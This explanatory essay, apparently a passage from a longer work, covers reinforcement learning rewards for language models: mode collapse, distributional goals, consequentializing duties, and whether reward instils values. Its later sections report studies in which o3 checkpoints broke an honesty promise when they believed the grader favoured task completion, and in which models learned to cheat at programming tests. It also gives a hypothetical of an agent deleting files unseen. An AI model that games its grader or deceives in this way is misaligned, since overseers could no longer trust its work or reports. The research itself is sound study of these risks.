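The remedy is to divide each answer's score by the fraction of the current group in which it appears. Suppose A and B are both correct, each with an original score of 1, and A appears in 12 of 16 samples and B in 4. A's score becomes 1/0.75 ≈ 1.33 and B's becomes 1/0.25 = 4. The mixture in which each answer's probability is proportional to its original score is then stable. On a grid with several equally good endpoints, a standard method mostly reached only one of them, while the modified method reached them all.

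The penalty doesn't guarantee variety either. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under the best policy, two answers with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β. If the reference model gives one correct answer 90 times as often as another, so does the best policy. When rewards differ, a weak penalty magnifies the difference. With β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.005 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward answer by e⁵, about 148. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a higher reward for good answers that the reference model rarely gives. With β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.1 × ln 90 ≈ 0.45 for the rarer correct answer would make the two equally likely.

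By the same arithmetic, a trained model can favor an answer much more strongly than the raters do. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, the Bradley–Terry rewards differ by ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. If the reference model gives A and B equally often and the penalty weight β is 1, the trained model gives A 60% of the time, matching the raters. With β = 0.1, it gives A 98% of the time, and with no penalty it always gives A.

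Lost variety can also make a model worse at problems it could previously solve by trying repeatedly. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving each of three problems on a single attempt, and so a 98% chance of solving each within eight attempts. If training makes it always solve two of them and never the third, its average success rate rises from 40% to 67% on a single attempt but falls from 98% to 67% over eight. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that training on verifiable rewards frequently improves single attempts but worsens results over several.

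Dymetman attributes part of the loss to the limits of what a network can represent. In his example, three of five possible answers are correct. One candidate policy is correct 93% of the time and spreads its correct answers much as the reference model does. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. The ideal policy is better than both, but training can't produce it if the network can't represent it. Of the two candidates, the repetitive one scores higher on the penalized objective whenever β is below about 0.064.

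A strong penalty can greatly reduce accuracy. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compares this penalty with replay, which trains the model again on correct solutions it found earlier. The experiments used a small model with half a billion parameters, and the following results are for β = 0.3.

| Task | Method | Diversity score | Success within eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
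| PantryPlan | Penalty | 0.931 | 82.5% |
| PantryPlan | Replay | 0.557 | 79.7% |
| MathIR | Penalty | 0.099 | 20.7% |
| MathIR | Replay | 0.039 | 81.6% |

On PantryPlan, the reference model's answers were already varied (diversity score 0.91), so staying close to it preserved variety without reducing accuracy. On MathIR, the penalty produced slightly more variety but far fewer correct answers.

Collapse is a problem when people want variety across separate answers. Korbak and colleagues argue that it would be a problem even with a perfect reward, because nobody wants a model that produces only the single best text. But someone who asks for the sum of two numbers does want the same answer every time. A model asked for ten story ideas can put all ten in one answer, and the reward can be higher when the ideas are more varied.

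### Goals about many answers at once

*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) distinguishes "pointwise" goals, which concern each text, from "distributional" goals, which concern all the texts together. For example, "every text is about sports" is a pointwise goal, while "half the texts mention a female character" is distributional because no single text can satisfy or violate it.

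Suppose a town has two equally good plumbers, and a company wants its assistant to recommend each to half the users. Without a penalty, no way of scoring individual answers makes the even split the only optimal policy, just as no reward made the quarry robot's coin toss the only optimal policy.

With the penalty, a score for single answers can produce the even split, but the right score depends on the reference model. Khalifa and colleagues look for the distribution closest to the reference model that meets such a target. When the target is a share strictly between 0 and 1, the solution multiplies the probability of every text with the desired feature by a constant factor, then rescales all probabilities to sum to 1. If the reference model names the first plumber 20% of the time, the factor has to be 4, which requires a reward of ln 4 ≈ 1.39 when β = 1. If it names the first plumber 80% of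 the time, the same even split requires a reward of −1.39.

The company also has to specify which group the split should hold within. A model could mention women in exactly half of its stories by making every nurse a woman and every pilot a man.

A more direct method is to score answers in groups. *Sample What You Say* (2026) describes a reward equal to 1 minus the amount by which an answer's share of the group exceeds its target share. If 12 of 16 answers name the first plumber and the target is one half, each of those answers earns 1 − (0.75 − 0.5) = 0.75, and each of the other four earns 1.25. The model then shifts towards the second plumber until the shares are even. *MaD-RL* (2026) lets developers choose uneven targets too, including ones that rule out some categories. In its experiments with uneven targets, scores based on KL divergence or a related measure came closer to the target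 than scores based on squared distance.

A group score is not a Markov reward for a single conversation, because it depends on what the model wrote in the others. The usual remedy, adding memory, would make it Markov by including the whole group in the state. But when people use the model, it typically can't see their other conversations, so it can't alternate between the plumbers as the watering robot could between its gardens. It has to choose at random each time.

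### What the text leaves out

A score computed from the text is the same for identical texts, whatever happens in the world. Suppose a coding agent runs a clean-up command that also deletes a colleague's files, but the transcript doesn't show the deletion. This run gets the same score as a harmless one with the same transcript. The developer could inspect the disk after each run and lower the score if files are missing. Training would then discourage commands in proportion to the average damage they cause, counting only the damage that the developer thought to look for.

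A language model can read only a limited amount of text at a time, and this limit is called its context window. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* defines the state as the contents of this window. An agent that works for days may produce more text than fits, so the software that runs it drops the oldest parts or has the model replace them with a summary. The state then no longer contains the full history.

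If the publisher's agent writes a whole book, its context window may no longer hold the first chapter by the time the agent reaches the tenth. An editor who reads the whole book can still give it 1 for consistent spelling and 0 for mixed spelling, but this score is no longer Markov in the agent's state, because the state is missing the earlier text. The robot at the back door has the same problem, since it can't tell how it left the front door.

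A note in the summary that the book uses British spelling would solve the problem because, like a reward machine, it records the part of the history that the reward depends on. The designer doesn't necessarily have to specify this note. If the model writes its own summaries, choosing what to keep is one of its actions, and training on the finished book's score can teach it to keep the note. But training can teach this only for information that affects the score. If a summary omits an instruction never to email a certain client, the omission doesn't lower the score in any training run where the agent has no reason to email that client.

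## From representing a value to instilling it

An agent that has lost the instruction about the client can finish training with a perfect score and email the client a month later. Finding the right reward is therefore only part of instilling a value. The claim that reinforcement learning can instill any value whatever rests on four premises:

1. Every value is a preference over outcomes or histories.
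2. Every such preference has a reward.
3. Training on that reward finds a policy that scores well.
4. An agent trained this way acts on the value in new situations.

A defender can strengthen the argument by letting the state include the whole history, allowing the reward to be as complicated as necessary, and requiring only that the right behaviour be optimal, not that every inferior policy be ranked correctly. She can also cite humans as an example. *Reward Function Design*, an essay about which rewards might produce agents that aren't ruthless, suggests that human social instincts prove such rewards exist. But this is better evidence that reward can instil some good values than that it can instil any value. People also learn by imitation and instruction, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of reward.

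### Can a duty be a ranking of outcomes?

The rule "Do not lie" applies to what each person does, not to how many lies the world should contain. Philosophers have tried to recast such rules as rankings of outcomes, which they call consequentializing. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes the basic method from a 1993 article by James Dreier, which is to count whatever matters about an action under the rule as part of the action's consequences. For example, if breaking promises is wrong, a broken promise makes an outcome worse.

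Suppose an office assistant run by a language model can tell one lie that will stop five people from telling one lie each. The rule forbids the assistant's lie. The table shows the assistant's score under three rewards.

| Reward | Tell the lie | Refuse | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 for every lie, whoever tells it | −1 | −5 | Lie |
| −1 for each of the assistant's own lies | −1 | 0 | Refuse |
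| −6 for each of its own lies, −1 for each lie by others | −6 | −5 | Refuse |

An assistant that minimizes the total number of lies breaks the rule. One that minimizes only its own lies follows the rule, however many lies other people tell. An assistant that maximizes the mixed reward also follows the rule here, but it would tell a lie that stopped seven others.

Most consequentializers, including Douglas Portmore, let the ranking of outcomes depend on who is choosing. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, Abe could stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking his own. A bystander has no good reason to prefer two broken promises to one. But Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he can rank the outcome in which he keeps his promise above the one in which they keep theirs.

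Brown argues that the method has limits. He counts a moral theory as consequentialist only if there is exactly one complete and transitive ranking of possible worlds on which the right acts in any choice are exactly those that lead to the best available worlds. He proves that a theory passes this test if and only if it meets three conditions.

- *Agent neutrality*: which worlds it is right to choose doesn't depend on who is choosing. The rule against lying fails this condition. If the choice is between a world where only Ann lies and one where only Ben lies, Ann should choose the world where Ben lies and Ben should choose the world where Ann lies. No single ranking fits both.
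- *No moral dilemmas*: every choice includes at least one right option. A theory fails if it absolutely forbids breaking promises and someone has made two promises that conflict.
- *Dominance*: if x is right and y is wrong in one choice, y is never right in a choice where x is available. Consider a theory that accepts any option with at least 80% of the well-being of the best one. If the options are worth 80, 100 and 120, then 100 is right and 80 is wrong. If they are worth 60, 80 and 100, then 80 is right too.

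Agent neutrality and dominance matter less in reinforcement learning than in moral philosophy. Each agent has its own reward, so Ann's and Ben's assistants can each lose reward for their own lies. A history also includes the state in which the agent chose, and so the options it had. This lets a reward give 1 for choosing 80 when the best alternative is 100, and 0 when it is 120. Brown objects that if rankings vary with the agent or the options, there is no longer a single good that everyone ought to maximize. That is a reason not to call the theory consequentialist, but a designer can still use the reward.

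A reward function can't represent the verdict that every option in a dilemma is wrong, because it always makes at least one of finitely many options optimal. It also can't rank the options in a circle, as a proposal mentioned in the encyclopedia does. The practical loss is small, though, because the agent has to do something. If the agent should apologize for the promise it breaks, the reward can take the apology into account.

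The rule against lying is harder to express over time. Suppose a lie today would spare the assistant a task that would force it to lie once on each of the next five days. With a reward of −1 per lie and γ = 0.9, the later lies carry a total discounted penalty of 3.69, compared with 1 for lying today, so the best choice is to lie today. A fixed discount makes refusing to lie today better only if γ is below about 0.51, and the assistant would then give anything a week away less than 1% of its full weight.

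Verdicts about cases where the assistant knows it would be lying don't determine what it should do when it is unsure. The philosopher Seth Lazar consequentializes his own duty-based theory so that he can apply decision theory to cases with imperfect information, but the method needs numbers that the verdicts don't provide. Suppose the assistant can stop the five lies by making a statement that it is 90% sure is true, and a false statement counts as a lie. If the reward for its own lie is −6, the expected reward is −0.6 for speaking and −5 for silence, so it should speak. If the reward is −60, the expected reward for speaking is −6, so it should stay silent. Yet both rewards forbid the lie when the assistant knows the statement is false. For an absolute ban, *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes a version in which each agent assigns infinite disvalue to her own lies, which raises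 the problems of absolute priorities again.

The most general method is to rank the outcome of every act a theory permits above the outcome of every alternative it forbids. The encyclopedia calls this the Footian Procedure, after Philippa Foot. Like the first section's method for making a policy optimal, it works for a very wide range of rules, but only if the designer already knows the verdict in every case.

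Two theories can also agree on every verdict for different reasons. The encyclopedia compares two people who maximize happiness, one because that produces the best outcome and the other because God wills it. They act alike until the believer becomes convinced that God wills something else. Before then, a preference over histories can't distinguish them, because their histories are the same. The premise that every value is a preference over histories is nearly true if valuing honesty means only saying honest things, but false if it means being honest for the right reason.

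The philosopher Iason Gabriel suggested in 2020 that a training method may suit some moral theories better than others. This is compatible with consequentializing, because some theories are much easier to recast than others. Total well-being is almost a reward already, while a ban on lying needs a separate penalty for each agent, and an absolute ban needs a ranked list. Abel and Ho make a similar point about goals in general. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" favour much the same behaviour, but planning a dish is easier than thinking of every restaurant to avoid.

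### The premise that the theorems address

The theorems apply directly only to the premise that every preference has a reward, which is false as stated. By the Markov Reward Theorem, no reward fully represents strict priorities over risks, limits on expected totals, or circular or incomplete preferences, however much the state records. The defender's weaker requirement, that some reward makes the desired behaviour optimal, is much easier to meet. Every deterministic behaviour is optimal under some reward if the state records everything the behaviour depends on. For a language model with a penalty for drifting from its reference model, almost any random behaviour is also optimal under some reward. The other two premises can fail even when the designer has such a reward.

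### Does training find a policy that scores well?

An existence theorem doesn't show how an agent gets from its current policy to a better one. The usual methods for training language models make an answer more likely if it scores above the other answers in its group, so a behaviour that never appears in any group gets no direct reinforcement.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses ideas from population genetics to predict the results. The prediction depends on how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning and on its selective advantage, which is how far its rewards exceed those of the alternatives, measured in standard deviations within a group. The behaviour's log-odds rise at a rate proportional to this advantage.

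If the log-odds of a behaviour rise by 0.02 per batch, a behaviour that starts in one answer in 1,000 appears in half of all answers after about 345 batches, and one that starts in one answer in a million does so after about 690. This assumes that the behaviour turns up during training. With 16 answers per group, a one-in-a-million behaviour appears in only about one group in 62,500.

The same equation implies that the average reward rises in proportion to the spread of rewards within groups. It levels off at roughly what the model could already achieve by making several attempts and keeping the best. The report's predictions, made after fitting one constant to a single run, had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains in each part of the reward across 318 runs. An accurate reward for honesty may therefore do little where the model never gives an honest answer.

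Designers can speed up learning by rewarding intermediate progress, but the extra rewards can change which behaviour is best. Abel and Ho describe a marathon runner whose goal is to beat her previous day's time. If her times alternate between 60 and 50 minutes and she gets 1 point for each minute of improvement, she earns 10 points every second day without getting any faster. Subtracting a point for each minute she slows down removes the incentive to alternate. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that extra rewards are guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged in every environment only if they take this form, a difference between scores for successive states.

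Training can also discard good behaviour. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) finds, in a mathematical model of training, that a correct strategy can become less likely if it is hard and specific to one field, while strategies that work more widely become more likely. A trained model can therefore score well on average and still lose the approach that a rare case requires.

Overall, this premise is a reasonable expectation when the model already succeeds some of the time, but it isn't true of every reward.

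### One score, many motives

Two agents that act identically in every training situation have the same return under every possible reward, so no reward can favour one over the other, even if they would act quite differently elsewhere.

Experiments on goal misgeneralization illustrated this problem in 2022. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describe the best-known example, from Langosco and colleagues. The designers of a video game agent rewarded it for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. "Get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" earned the same reward on every training level, so training couldn't separate them.

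Psychologists use a similar test on animals. Abel and Ho describe moving the water in a maze after a rat has learned where to find it. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, it was pursuing the water, and if it keeps going there, it was following a habit.

In the same year, Alex Turner argued in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward doesn't have to become what an agent wants. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A robot rewarded for picking up litter, for example, may become more likely to grab litter when it is nearby, without having any concept of reward.

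That argument is still correct about what is possible, but today's language models do know about graders, the programs or models that score their answers. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way the designers didn't intend, like the boat in a racing game that spun in circles. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what would earn high reward and acting on the answer. The boat wasn't reward-seeking, because it had no concept of reward. A model can also seek reward without hacking, for example by deciding not to cheat on a programming test because a grader would probably notice.

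Rewards can also spread traits that have nothing to do with motives. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) explain this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In a simple version, where answers become more common in proportion to their reward, the change in a trait's average equals its covariance with the reward, divided by the average reward.

Suppose half of a model's answers are right and get a reward of 1, and the rest are wrong and get 0. If 60% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones sound confident, the covariance between confidence and reward is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.5. The share of confident answers then rises by 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, from 50% to 60%, even though the reward doesn't depend on tone. In tests on language models, Soubki and colleagues found that their version of the equation closely tracked how traits changed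 during training.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model whose goal is honesty and a model whose goal is its grader's approval give the same answers as long as the grader rewards honesty. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished between these goals by changing what the model believed about the grader.

Researchers trained two copies of a model on synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, about what different authorities wanted. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents never described how AI models behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

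They did this with an early and a late checkpoint (saved version) from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the evidence of reward-seeking comes mainly from the drop to 9%. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents substantially lowered the rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect the documents reminded the model of honesty in general.

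They found a similar trend when the grader and the users differed on style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. Across 14 programming tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more on average, though the strength of the trend varied by test. Behaviour changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against a fictional EU law. The researchers also checked the method on models they had trained to please one particular authority, and it identified the correct authority each time.

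In another test, training the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to cheat for reward raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

This is strong evidence against the premise that a trained agent will act on the intended value. The late checkpoint could behave honestly, but whether it did depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted, as the believer's conduct depended on what God willed. The method doesn't show whether a model wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. A commenter on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* warns against assuming that late o3 simply wanted reward within each task, and concludes that "we can't tell what it is".

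This reward-seeking doesn't appear in every model trained with reinforcement learning. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. Models also differ in how readily they learn to cheat. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, the Qwen models learned to cheat on programming problems very slowly unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for ways to cheat.

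### Why reward-seeking might spread

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* proposes that training favours a pattern of thought to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that gets it selected. Training can therefore favour either a wish to be honest or a wish to please an accurate grader. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the features that make reward-seeking plausible, such as its simplicity as a goal, also make several related motives plausible.

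Varied training might favour reward-seeking. Suppose a model trains for 1,000 updates, split evenly across 10 environments, each with its own useful habit. Each habit gets at most about 100 updates, while a strategy of working out what the grader rewards could gain from all 1,000. With 100 environments, each habit gets at most about 10. *Physics of RL* finds this kind of effect in a toy model, where enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate by the end of training even if it starts out very rare.

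In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organizations measure the effects that such arguments describe. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. They aim to identify the pressures that make misaligned traits more common so that developers can address the cause.

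Reward-seeking may also persist under the usual remedy for goal misgeneralization, training on more varied cases. Moving the coin around the level teaches the game-playing agent that running to the right isn't enough. But a language model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward in each new case gets full reward there too, so, as Højmark and colleagues point out, training has nothing to penalize.

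### Teaching a value without its reward

A value that no Markov reward can represent may still be teachable. The dam council prefers the plan with the lower risk of failure and compares power only when the risks are equal. No reward ranks every gamble this way, but the council can state its rule in one sentence, and a program that can follow that rule and estimate the risks can rank any two plans as the council would.

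One way to teach such values is to use a different kind of objective. Abel and Ho list several that can express more than Markov rewards, including ranked objectives, constraints, "satisficing", which accepts any good enough option, and programs that compute rewards and can refer to time and combine simpler goals. Some of these are harder to optimize than a Markov reward, so an objective that expresses a value may still fail to instill it.

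One advantage of written principles over a table of rewards is that a capable reader can combine them with other goals and new information. Abel and Ho give the example of a runner who wants to avoid injury, learns that stretching helps, and starts to stretch.

They also show why combining goals can be better than combining examples of behaviour. Suppose a rat knows two routes to a big yellow cheese, one that collects a blue cheese on the way and one that collects a pink cheese. Averaging the routes might take the rat straight to the yellow cheese, missing the other two. If the rat combines the goals before planning, it can find a route that collects all three.

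The experiments on reward-seeking also provide evidence that text alone can change behaviour. The model only learned to predict the words of the synthetic documents, without any reward, yet this cut the late checkpoint's rate of broken promises from about 87% to 9%. The documents did this by changing the model's beliefs about the grader, so they didn't necessarily make it value honesty. The early checkpoint broke fewer promises whichever set of documents it read, which is a better sign that text can encourage honesty directly, though the researchers' explanation for this result is only a suspicion.

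Examples can also teach a general disposition, including a bad one. EleutherAI fine-tuned models, again without a reward, on examples of some ways to cheat at programming, then tested whether they would cheat in other ways. The GPT-OSS models cheated significantly more in these new ways, while the Qwen models did so only when the prompt explicitly asked them to cheat.

What a model learns from text and examples can also determine which tendencies reinforcement learning later strengthens. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" process, in which a model's initial tendencies affect which ones grow. A developer could therefore teach honesty first, so that honest answers are already common when reinforcement learning begins.

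That head start may not last if later rewards favour something else, or if the model learns to treat the principles as one more thing the grader rewards. In 2025 work cited by Højmark and colleagues, alignment training generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. A developer who teaches honesty from written principles therefore has to check, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3, whether the model stays honest when it believes the grader would rate a lie higher.
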